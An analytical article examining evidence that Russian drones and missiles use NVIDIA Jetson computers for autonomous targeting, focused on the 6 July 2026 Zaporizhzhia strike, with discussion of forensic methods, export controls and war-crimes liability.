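Later that month the agency examined a Shahed-136 of a new series, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. It contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, according to *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025). DroneXL (2026) also lists a satellite-navigation system among the parts of this drone, the MS001, so it probably uses coordinates, although a Ukrainian general quoted there, Vladyslav Klochkov, called it "a digital predator" that "doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks".

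UNITED24 Media is more cautious than the general, writing that the computer "is believed to enable" target recognition and guidance in the last part of the flight. Some of the other equipment would be equally useful to a human pilot. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* describes wreckage, apparently of the same variant, with a radio modem that would let operators steer the drone from up to 150 kilometres away.

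The agency runs War & Sanctions, a public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. The database's entry for this computer, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), has a photograph, the product name, the manufacturer and the country of the manufacturer's headquarters. It has no serial number, date of manufacture or information about software. The agency invites readers to send in what they know about the part's origin and use.

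The entry identifies the computer as a developer kit. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* says such kits are for developing and testing software, not for use in finished products. The MS001 may therefore have been experimental, or its builders may have used whatever they could buy.

Russian aircraft launch the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile from up to 300 kilometres away. On 12 August 2026 the agency announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in one. It said only that the part "may indicate that artificial intelligence technologies are being implemented in the missile" (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). Analysts cited in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* think the computer probably processes pictures from a Chinese optical module to detect targets and correct the missile's course.

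News reports disagree about what else was in the missile. The announcement covered 35 components, including parts of a passive radar seeker, a sensor that homes in on air-defence radar signals. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that all 35 came from the S-71M, whereas Levytska writes that they came from "samples of Russian weaponry". Her version seems more likely, because both articles say that Russia has begun fitting this seeker to Geran-2 drones, its version of the Shahed. If the missile had the seeker, it might be able to find its own targets as Israel's Harpy does, regardless of what the Jetson was for.

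### From a wreck to a supplier

A hardware examination begins by establishing where and when someone found the weapon and who has handled it since. Without that record, an outsider can't rule out that someone mixed up parts from two wrecks. Conflict Armament Research, an independent organisation that documents weapons in war zones, describes its procedure in *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). Its investigators photograph every item, record the date and location, and interview the forces holding it. They don't base findings on pictures from social media, whose origin is often hard to verify. The War & Sanctions entry for the MS001's computer doesn't record where the drone fell or who removed the part.

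Examiners then identify each part from its shape and markings, which can mislead them. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an archive of munitions photographs, shows a module from a Russian Gerbera drone labelled as an ordinary industrial modem. Ukrainian military sources identified it as a more capable device that links several drones in a network. The German company Bosch told DW that a fuel pump listed on the Ukrainian database was "not a Bosch product" and might be a counterfeit, but confirmed that a switch from a Shahed was its own.

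The country in such a list is also easy to misread. Dovhaniuk, in *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, says the S-71M's computer was manufactured in the United States, but the MS001 entry in the same database lists the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters. OODA Loop reports that the computer is an Orin NX 16GB, and NVIDIA gives that model's origin as "China or USA".

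Serial numbers and date codes show when a factory made a part, and a weapon cannot have been finished before its newest part was made. Conflict Armament Research used this method on a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. The codes indicated that more than three quarters of the components were made from 2021 to 2023, according to Reuters' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks*.

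Dovhaniuk reports that the S-71M's computer dates from March 2025, while HotHardware reports that markings show the processor was "packaged as recently as October 2025". If both describe the same unit, at least one date is probably wrong, because a computer can't be finished before its processor is packaged. Either date would mean that Russia was not using up stock from before the 2022 invasion.

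The Insider reports that The New York Times sent Nvidia photographs of hardware from drones that Ukraine recovered in 2026, and that the company agreed they showed Jetson Orins. Photographs are enough to identify the model, but Nvidia could not tell from them which weapon a module had been in.

The last step is tracing, which means following the part from one seller to the next. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* describes how the organisation sends formal requests to manufacturers, suppliers and export licensing authorities to find out when and where a part left legitimate hands. But Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research says in The Record's *Ukraine’s drone whisperers* that chip makers see very little of their own supply chains, and that the trouble usually starts after a large distributor has sold to a smaller one or to an intermediary.

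Customs records can help when companies don't answer. Researchers at CNS, an American centre that studies weapons proliferation, identified a chip's product line from a picture of a Russian Orlan-10 drone, then searched for it in Russian import data from January 2017 to October 2021. They found ten matches, two of which led to a wholesaler in St Petersburg, where the drone's manufacturer is based. This is a good lead, but it doesn't prove that the wholesaler sold the chip in that drone, because the product has many other buyers.

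### Nvidia's reply and the export rules

Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped selling directly to the country in 2022, and the Jetson model in the S-71M came out a year later, according to OODA Loop. In 2025 the company told Tom's Hardware that Jetsons "are not available in Russia and are not designed for military purposes", and that it would stop supplying any distributor that broke US export controls. In August 2026 it said that resellers offer many second-hand Jetsons and that it cannot track products after selling them. Second-hand sales may explain some of the finds, but they are a less plausible explanation for the S-71M's computer, which was at most 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find.

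The United States, the European Union and Britain have each banned exports of dual-use electronics and computers to Russia, TechRadar reports, and Nvidia refers to possible violations of US controls. Tom's Hardware writes that US export controls cover the large AI processors in data centres but not small modules like the Jetson Orin, which is misleading for Russia but roughly right for most countries. Exporters can send the modules to most destinations without a licence because Nvidia classifies them as 5A992.C, an American category for mass-market products with encryption.

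The ban is hard to enforce because a Jetson can be sold legally elsewhere before it reaches Russia. NVIDIA's list of sales regions for the Orin NX includes China and Hong Kong but not Russia. US officials consider China and Hong Kong major transit points for restricted technology on its way to Russia, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. These general findings don't establish what route any particular Jetson took. The agency named two Russian and two Chinese companies that it says helped supply or assemble parts for the V2U, but Hubina's account doesn't connect any of them with the Jetson.

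### One computer, three uses

NVIDIA says its Jetson modules ship blank, so what a module does in a weapon depends on the software the weapon's builders install. The same module can run visual navigation, target lock or target selection.

You can't tell from a phrase such as "AI-powered" which use is meant. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), for example, uses "machine vision" to describe target lock, in which software memorises an image of a target and locks onto it even if it moves. The Institute for Science and International Security found from materials it reviewed that the Lancet-3, an older Russian loitering munition, also contained a Jetson.

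In 2022, Conflict Armament Research found identical parts in the onboard computers of a Kh-101 cruise missile and a Ka-52 helicopter, which has a crew. Someone who found only those parts could not tell whether a person had been on board, let alone who had picked a target.

A weapon's other equipment can narrow the possibilities. The V2U's laser sensor points at the ground, which suits navigation or measuring height. A modem or radio shows that a person could have taken part. The table compares the published evidence.

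| | V2U | Shahed MS001 | S-71M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for navigation | Single satellite-navigation module, downward laser sensor, large drive | Satellite-navigation system, infrared camera | Optical module |
| Means for a person to steer | Live video over the mobile network | Radio modem, apparently on the same variant | Unclear |
| Claim about software | Searches for and selects targets | Believed to recognise targets | "May indicate" AI |
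| Reported behaviour in combat | Groups circling and diving at a village | No specific attack cited as evidence | No specific attack cited as evidence |
| Support for autonomous selection | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |

The evidence is strongest for the V2U because people have described what it did in the air as well as what was inside it. Even so, Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes its navigation as perhaps its most interesting feature and its targeting as harder to assess, because it is unclear what objects the software had learned to attack.

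### Were the V2U flights training the software?

Much of what is known about how the V2U is used comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who has inspected recovered examples. In May 2025 he reported that Russia was flying 30 to 50 of them a day in three areas of the front. He believed the purpose was to train the software. At that rate, a month would supply pictures from 900 to 1,500 missions in the places where Russia wanted the drone to work.

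Calibre Defence calls this view an assumption and points out that it holds only if the Russians recover the drones or receive their data. A drone that explodes destroys its own recordings, but the V2U's mobile connection could have sent pictures back before impact. The same connection would also have let a pilot steer the drone. If the flights were for training, pilots may have chosen the targets themselves to give the software correct examples to learn from. Beskrestnov's explanation is therefore stronger evidence that Russia was working towards autonomous target selection than that the V2U was already doing it.

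One attack seems to support the opposite conclusion. Beskrestnov reported that on 24 May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Some had coloured markings on their wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise one another. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have failed to tell civilian from military targets, or that someone had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because troops on both sides use them.

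Pilots could also have directed the attack over the mobile network. The circling and the markings make some coordination by software more likely, but software can keep drones in formation while a person assigns their targets. Without a recording or files from one of the seven drones, choosing between these explanations is mostly guesswork.

In summer 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, reported finding the V2U's combination of camera and computer on another drone, the Molniya, this time with no control antenna. He called the find a bad sign and recalled his earlier warnings that Russia was using the V2U to train its software, according to Digi24. The find fits that theory, but a manufacturer might also copy a working design without having trained software on the V2U's flights. He also said autonomous target selection was still in the early stages of combat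 testing in both Russia and Ukraine, a more modest description than Ukraine's intelligence agency had given of the V2U a year earlier.

### Evidence from one side of the war

All three examinations come from Ukraine's military intelligence, and Beskrestnov works closely with the Ukrainian military. The many articles about the finds mostly repeat the same announcements, so they add little independent support. In July 2026 TechRadar noted that nobody else had confirmed the agency's classification of the V2U as AI-enabled.

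By March 2026, the agency's database listed 5,534 components from 190 weapons. Its officials say evidence of foreign technology is important for monitoring sanctions, according to TechRadar, so the agency has a reason to emphasise Western parts and to present what they do as alarming.

That bias is a bigger problem for claims about software than for claims about parts. Manufacturers can dispute a wrong identification of a part, as Bosch did. Nvidia did not deny in its replies that its computers were turning up in Russian weapons, but no outside company can check what Russian programmers installed on them.

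Conflict Armament Research would be a natural choice to check these weapons independently. Its investigators physically examined Russian missiles, drones and a helicopter in Ukraine in July 2022 and identified more than 650 models of foreign component, which supports the general view that Russia depends on imported electronics. But that work came before all three of these weapons, and the organisation does not appear to have published an examination of any of them. It would also have to rely on Ukraine for access, as it did in 2022, when it documented items that Ukrainian authorities had recovered.

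Outside examiners could confirm the parts and record who had held them, but they would need to copy the stored data to learn about target selection. The obvious place to start in the V2U is its 128-gigabyte drive. Terrain images alone would suggest visual navigation. A list of object classes, such as the one investigators later reported finding in the Molniya, would be evidence that the software was built to recognise targets.

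## The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026: from wreckage to a finding about software

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded close to people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation in which Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic examiners said that the drone had no pilot and that its software had picked the final target.

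The investigation's best evidence is a set of files from an onboard computer. Nobody published such files for the Kargu-2 in Libya. This account of the findings relies on Meduza, The Insider and Tom's Hardware, which summarized the newspaper's article. The three agree on most points, but their agreement doesn't confirm the findings because they all retell the same investigation.

### Drones without antennas

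The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive and flies 30 to 60 kilometres, depending on the version, according to 24 Канал. Most Molniyas are piloted. Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who inspected recovered V2Us, says in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. Identifying a wreck as a Molniya therefore gives almost no evidence of whether a person or software chose its target.

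Ukraine says Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May, according to Meduza. On 1 July, Beskrestnov reported the first Molniya without a control antenna. According to BlackSeaNews (2026), he said search, navigation and strike would "soon" be fully autonomous, so he was not yet claiming that this drone had chosen its own target.

Two days later he made a stronger claim. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes him as calling the drone an "AI-enabled autonomous version" that Russia was now using en masse in the city. He may have learned more in between, but the article mentions only a photograph and no new examination of the software. He also warned residents that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer protect them.

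### The evening of 6 July

The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov (not the former defence minister of the same surname), said Russian drones had been attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia since that morning. Irtafax (2026), a small Ukrainian outlet, reports that Ukrainian forces brought down 58 drones over the city in 24 hours, including Molniyas.

The New York Times reports that Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and hit the wall. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Bubynets tried to run as the drone came towards her and died in hospital.

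In the first official account, quoted that evening by РБК-Україна, the governor said a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. He reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, and did not mention an apartment building or autonomous targeting.

Early accounts are often incomplete, and a blast against a nearby wall could also damage cars at the station. But the group had about six drones, so a second one may have hit the grounds. If so, investigators would have to establish which explosion killed the three people before linking their deaths to one drone's software. The summaries by Meduza, The Insider and Tom's Hardware don't address the difference.

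### What the investigators found

The investigators' case begins with the absence of an antenna, which a pilot needs to fly a drone by radio. This evidence is most reliable when the drone is intact, because an explosion can destroy or scatter small parts. Meduza reports that Ukrainian forces had recovered some drones largely intact because the warheads failed to detonate.

Ukrainian air-defence officials also say none of the six drones was transmitting. But receivers can miss a signal, and Beskrestnov had warned earlier that Russia was flying some Molniyas on frequencies most detectors don't cover. Radio silence is therefore weak evidence by itself, but much stronger when the drones also lack antennas.

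Meduza lists the drones' arrival in waves among the reasons for thinking they were autonomous, but this is weak evidence because an army can launch piloted drones in waves too.

Each recovered drone had a video camera and a small computer, which Nvidia identified from photographs as a Jetson Orin. As with the V2U, this equipment alone doesn't establish who or what picked the target.

Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, which cites Ukrainska Pravda, names a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202, in a recovered autonomous Molniya. Both identifications could be correct, because a drone often carries a flight controller, which keeps it stable, alongside a computer that analyses images. But Mediafax describes the FlyCore as the computer with the AI built in. If Russia has two versions of the autonomous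 Molniya, files from one are poor evidence of what the other could do.

The files are the most informative find. Ukrainian officials say the Jetson was not encrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images stored on it. These images are evidence of visual navigation, which drones on both sides of the war use. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, for example, describes drones that find their way by spotting landmarks. Terrain images can help show where people sent a drone, but not what it was meant to attack there.

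The specialists also read code that they say specified which classes of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. According to Rzeczpospolita, these included propane tanks. Someone probably trained the software on propane tanks deliberately, because the best-known public collection of training images for such software covers 80 everyday classes, including trucks and dogs, but not propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, says in Rzeczpospolita that the training took place in virtual reality, which suggests that at least some of the images were synthetic.

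Software that only suggests targets to a pilot could also use a list of object classes, but a drone with no link to the ground cannot send a pilot suggestions. The missing antenna and the class list are therefore much stronger evidence together than either is alone.

### Five explanations

The evidence has to be weighed against every reasonable account of how the drone reached the station. A pilot could have flown it by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Without a pilot, it could have used its terrain images to navigate to a fixed aim point, such as the centre of the station, or searched for one particular object, perhaps a tank that a planner had marked in a reconnaissance photograph before launch. The last possibility, and the only one in which software selected the target, is that the drone searched for anything in a class such as "propane tank" and attacked what it found.

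| Evidence | Radio pilot | Fibre-optic pilot | Fixed aim point with visual navigation | Target marked before launch | Selection by object class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Strongly against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No radio signals detected | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Camera | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Jetson Orin | Possible, not needed | Possible, not needed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
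| Stored terrain images | Possible, not needed | Possible, not needed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code naming object classes | Possible, to help the pilot | Possible, to help the pilot | Not needed | Possible, to find the marked object again | Fits best |

The missing antenna almost rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio. Russia had already removed the radio link from another drone, the V2U. According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov reported at least three V2Us without the mobile-network modem that earlier ones carried.

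It is possible but unlikely that a pilot steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable. This is harder to rule out than radio control, because a drone on a cable needs no control antenna and sends no radio signals. But the drone would have carried a spool and trailed at least 14 kilometres of cable, and none of the accounts mentions either. Beskrestnov found only a camera and a computer in the Molniya he described on 1 July. A pilot with clear video would also have little use for stored terrain images.

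A fixed aim point, a marked target and selection by object class fit the first five rows equally well. Without the code, an investigator would have no reason to prefer any of them, so the finding that software chose the target depends on the code.

As an invented example, suppose an investigator starts by giving each of these three explanations a probability of one third. Suppose also that code naming propane tanks would be found in 5% of drones flying to a fixed aim point, 20% of drones looking for a marked target and 95% of drones selecting by class. Finding the code would then raise the probability of selection by class to 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.95), or about 79%. The real percentages are unknown, but the code is clear evidence for selection by class as long as it would be much rarer in the other two kinds of drone.

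The closest alternative explanation is still that a person marked the target before launch. A planner might mark one tank at the station and use a general propane-tank detector to help the drone find it again. The code could look much the same, but a person would have selected the tank. To tell the two explanations apart, investigators would need to know whether the mission file also held a picture or the exact position of one particular tank, but the published accounts mention neither.

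How much the software decided also depends on how many objects at the station matched its list of target classes. If only one tank was visible, a planner who chose that station and loaded "propane tank" had in effect chosen the object. With six tanks, or with fuel dispensers also on the list, the software would have had several objects to choose from. The summaries don't include the number of matching objects, and the full list of classes has not been published. If "car" was on it, for example, the drone could have been heading for a customer's vehicle.

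### Which drone did the files come from?

Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Reporters saw two other drones, which Rzeczpospolita says had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The accounts differ on where the files came from. Meduza refers to the computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", while Tom's Hardware describes unencrypted modules from both this attack and intact test drones. The Insider reports that experts found Jetsons in the wreckage of "other" Russian drones, then describes the data on "the module" without saying which drone it came from.

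Files from the fatal drone would be the best evidence. Files from another drone in the group would be nearly as good, because the crew probably loaded all six for the same mission. Files from an earlier test drone would be weaker evidence, because the Russians could have changed the object classes or the software between flights.

In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the code came from neither the fatal drone nor one loaded the same way, and that it would then be no evidence about the fatal flight. The probability of selection by class is then 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 70%, which is still more likely than not but well short of certain.

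The drones whose software investigators can read may not be typical either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) reports that an autonomous Molniya intercepted over Zaporizhzhia carried a second detonation circuit that would destroy the drone if someone opened its top cover. Perhaps the builders saw no need for encryption because they expected nobody to recover a working computer. Investigators learn mostly from drones that malfunctioned or that Ukraine shot down, and early prototypes may be more common among these than among drones that exploded as intended.

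### Did the software choose anything on this flight?

Even files from the fatal drone would mainly show what its software was set up to do. The crash raises some doubt about how much of that the software did. It can recognise a tank only if the camera can see it, and a drone flying straight at a visible target would hit a building on the way only if it sank below the straight line to the target or drifted off it.

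The software may have recognised a tank and steered towards it before the drone lost height or drifted into the building. The drone could also have crashed while following its stored route, before it recognised anything, with the tanks still hidden behind the building. Rzeczpospolita writes that the drone began to descend sharply towards the station, which makes it more likely that the attack had begun, but a drone following a stored route to a fixed point might also have descended there.

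A record from the flight could settle this if it showed what the software detected, when, and which detection it used to steer. The ALMA drone in Sweden keeps a database of its detections, and a similar database in a Molniya might survive a partial explosion. Meduza, The Insider, Tom's Hardware, Hindustan Times and Rzeczpospolita do not mention such a record in their accounts. The software may never have made one, because its builders had no radio link for collecting the data and did not expect the drone to come back.

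This gap helps explain why the target remains uncertain. Hindustan Times calls the propane tanks only the "most likely" choice, and Meduza gives them as an example of what such a drone might pick.

Even without a flight record, examiners could partly test whether the software had chosen a target. If they have the recognition model, they could run it on pictures of the station taken from the direction and height of the drone's approach. If the model marked the tanks in most pictures taken from points before the building got in the way, it would be plausible that the software had selected one. If it detected nothing except in pictures taken from past the building, the claim that it had already chosen a target would be doubtful. None of the accounts mentions such a test.

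### Who has checked the finding

Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who work with them. They have the best access to the wreckage, but Ukraine also benefits when other governments see Russian weapons as a new danger. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that machines now decide on strikes and that the technology is a risk to the whole world. His command knows what flew over the city, but his remarks claim more than the published evidence about this flight supports.

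The newspaper's reporters saw two drones and photographed the Nvidia computer inside each, which added some independent evidence. Nvidia then confirmed the computers' model. The confirmation is credible because Nvidia had little reason to want its product in a Russian weapon. But the photographs and the confirmation show only what the hardware was, not what its code does.

No account describes anyone independent of Ukraine examining the files. Kushnikov's institute is Ukrainian. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, assessed the importance of the findings, but no account describes her examining the modules.

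Ukraine has a fair reason not to publish everything, since a full list of object classes would show Russia how much Ukraine had learned. Beskrestnov said on 3 July that military colleagues would work on a response without publicity. Investigators could still give an outside laboratory a copy of the files if it agreed to publish only its conclusions. Ukrainian law enforcement has opened a criminal case over the day's attacks, according to Irtafax, so a court may eventually test the evidence.

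None of the five accounts of the investigation reports a Russian reply to its findings, and the lack of a reported reply doesn't prove them. On 1 July, before the strike, Life.ru (2026), a pro-government Russian outlet, wrote approvingly about the Molniya without a control antenna. The article was retelling Beskrestnov's post, so it doesn't independently confirm his description.

Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting around propane tanks at odd angles to confuse image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. They take the threat seriously, but they could be wrong about the software. The sheeting may eventually provide better evidence. If drones regularly missed covered tanks but kept hitting uncovered ones at similar stations, a fixed aim point would become a less likely explanation, because a drone flying to a stored position wouldn't need to recognise the tank. The accounts don't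 give hit rates for covered and uncovered tanks.

### Three choices

People chose to attack the petrol station, or at least the small area around it. Hindustan Times reports that operators launched the drones towards the station and left them to find a target there. The summaries don't explain how investigators know this, but the stored route may have led there.

Other attacks make it more likely. Beskrestnov says in Gwara Media (2026) that Russian troops had used AI-driven V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. 24 Канал lists attacks on stations in Sumy on 4 July, Izium on 5 July and Kharkiv on 6 July. The Izium attack apparently used Tornado-S rocket artillery, which can't search for petrol stations, so people must have chosen that target. Russian forces were evidently choosing petrol stations as targets that week, whichever weapon they used.

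Software reportedly made the second choice, which object at the station to attack. The object classes in the code support this choice, and leaving it to software would make the drone an autonomous weapon. The people who loaded those classes still decided which kinds of object the software could choose from.

The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building. Nobody is reported to have chosen them, and the summaries don't suggest that the software identified them as targets or even detected them. But anyone who sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect staff and drivers to be nearby, and earlier strikes that day had already wounded civilians. Both facts are relevant to legal responsibility.

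A drone flying to a fixed point at the station could also have hit the same wall and caused the same deaths. Letting the software choose its target in flight may have made the crash more likely, because a planner who fixes the aim point can route the drone around tall buildings, while software that picks a tank on arrival may steer along a path nobody planned. Without a flight record, nobody can tell whether that happened.

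Short descriptions of the strike often merge these choices. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In the accounts based on the New York Times investigation, people selected the station and the drone missed it. The mistake presents a human decision to attack a civilian business as a decision by software. Minaiev's statement that machines are deciding to strike has a similar weakness, since people had decided on a strike before the drones took off.

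### The first documented case of what?

According to Bondar, no one had previously documented a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this claim conditional on the findings being confirmed, but Tom's Hardware, The Insider and Hindustan Times leave out that condition.

Her claim covers only civilians, so it doesn't conflict with Mykhailo Fedorov's statement that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024. It also covers only Russian drones, not mines or other older weapons that act without an operator. The phrase "using fully autonomous targeting" describes how the drone was operating, and would arguably still apply if the drone had crashed before selecting a tank.

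Others have overstated the claim. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". That would include the deaths of soldiers and deaths caused by any kind of weapon, and Russian mines had killed people without anyone approving the individual attack long before July 2026.

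Bondar also called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Rzeczpospolita. Repeated finds of the same computer are useful evidence for that claim about a Russian programme. The code is better evidence about this strike, because the drone could have carried the computer only for navigation.

"Documented" may be the most important word in her claim, because earlier autonomous strikes could have killed civilians and looked like ordinary drone attacks, especially if the explosion destroyed the computer. When seven V2Us dived at vehicles and people at a market in Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, for example, nobody published files that could show whether software had picked the targets.

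## Who could be held responsible for the Zaporizhzhia strike

A court can convict someone of a war crime only if prosecutors prove what that person did and their state of mind, which is harder to prove when software chose the target. A state is responsible for whatever its armed forces do, even if software chose the target. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the case against individuals is stronger for the attack on the petrol station than for the three deaths.

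### Was the station a lawful target?

If the station was a military objective, attacking it was not a crime in itself, and a prosecutor could object only to the harm to civilians around it. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions governs the question because both Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, as the Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* notes. Under Article 52(2), the station was a military objective only if it made an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offered a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

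In *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at the US military academy, applies this test to fuel sites. The prevailing view is that an oil installation's status depends on how the enemy uses it now or is likely to use it later, though some scholars consider every such installation military by nature. A site that serves both soldiers and civilians can qualify, and the threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. A station that regularly fuelled army vehicles could therefore be a lawful target even if most of its customers were civilians.

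Russia openly attacks petrol stations. Its defence ministry said it had hit at least 25, according to Sputnik's *Russia Starves Ukrainian Army of Fuel With New Tactic* (2026), a Russian state-media report published five days before the strike. In the report, military analyst Alexei Leonkov calls the stations legitimate targets because the Ukrainian army's supply routes rely on civilian equipment.

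Ukrainian statements conflict on whether the army uses commercial fuel stations. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is hitting Ukrainian fuel stations 20 times a week* (2026) reports that Vitalii Kim, the governor of Mykolaiv region, says the army does not refuel at them, but it also quotes Serhii Bratchuk, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Volunteer Army, who says the strikes make it harder to refuel the pickups, buggies and quad bikes that operate along the front. Bratchuk's remark is more credible because it doesn't help Ukraine's legal case. Gulf News' *'To make the civilians leave'* also reports that soldiers and civilians queued together for fuel in the front-line town of Izium.

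Some stations near the front may therefore be lawful targets. But Leonkov's argument would cover every petrol station in Ukraine, while Article 52(2) requires evidence about the particular station attacked. In case of doubt, the protocol presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not serving the military. The press accounts of the 6 July strike give no evidence that army vehicles refuelled at this station. Propane is also an unlikely military supply, since most army vehicles burn diesel or petrol. However, an exploding propane tank could put the whole station out of action.

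Based on the public evidence, the station was probably civilian. The software could not have determined this, because a propane tank looks the same whether soldiers or civilians buy fuel there. Whoever chose the station therefore had to check before launch whether it was civilian.

### The launch crew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines three war crimes that might fit the strike. Two are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and intentionally directing one at civilian objects. The third is launching an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

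Attacking a civilian object is the easiest of these to prove against the crew. A prosecutor would have to show that the crew directed the drone at the station, that the station was civilian, and that the crew meant to attack it and knew the facts that made it civilian. The ICC's definition doesn't require damage, so the crime would be complete even though the drone missed. If the whole station was civilian, the prosecutor could win without establishing whether a planner marked one tank in advance or the software would have picked one on arrival.

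Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to this station. To prove that in court, a prosecutor would want the stored route, the written order and testimony from a crew member. The crew's briefing matters most, because crew members who honestly believed that the army refuelled there did not intend to attack a civilian object. Following orders would excuse them only if they had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful.

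### The three deaths and the mental element

The deaths are harder to prosecute because nobody is reported to have aimed at the victims. Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind: wanting a death, knowing that it is practically certain, recklessness (being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway), and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen).

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The accused must have meant to cause a consequence, such as a death, or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". In their 2014 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeal judges took that phrase to mean virtual certainty, a standard that recklessness does not meet.

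The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the judges held that this word includes recklessness but not negligence.

Lawyers who want the ICC to follow the Galić judgment argue that Article 30 allows for exceptions and that the older law provides one. Their opponents reply that the Statute defines the crime with the word "intentionally", and that the states negotiating it left recklessness out of Article 30. The opponents have the better reading of the text, but it would make a commander who shells a crowded district, hoping to hit soldiers and indifferent to everyone else, harder to convict at the ICC than at the Yugoslavia tribunal.

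Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, which killed four people and injured 29 (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Russia’s new target*). If the four dead include the three people killed on the evening of 6 July, at most two of the 54 strikes, or fewer than 4%, killed anyone.

Launching one such drone therefore carried a serious risk of killing someone, but a death was far from a virtual certainty. A crew that understood the risk and launched anyway was reckless, which would support a conviction under the Galić approach but probably not under Article 30. Most of these strikes came after 6 July, so the figures measure the danger but are not evidence of what the crew knew. The crew may have known that attacks earlier that day had wounded people at stations in the city.

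Recklessness alone would not prove the charge of attacking civilians, because people must also have been the object of the attack. The crew could say it was attacking fuel tanks and the bystanders were incidental. An order to frighten drivers away from petrol stations would be good evidence against that defence. Ukrainian officials believe the campaign was meant to do this, but have not published such an order.

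The crime of causing excessive harm matters mainly if the station was a lawful target. A court would compare the harm the accused foresaw at launch with the advantage they expected then. The city's figures average about 0.07 deaths and 0.5 injuries per strike, while the advantage would be depriving some light military vehicles of one station's fuel. A judge might well find that harm disproportionate. But the prosecutor would have to prove the accused knew that civilians would be harmed and that the harm would be clearly excessive. A crew may not know the target's military value, so a planner is a more plausible defendant.

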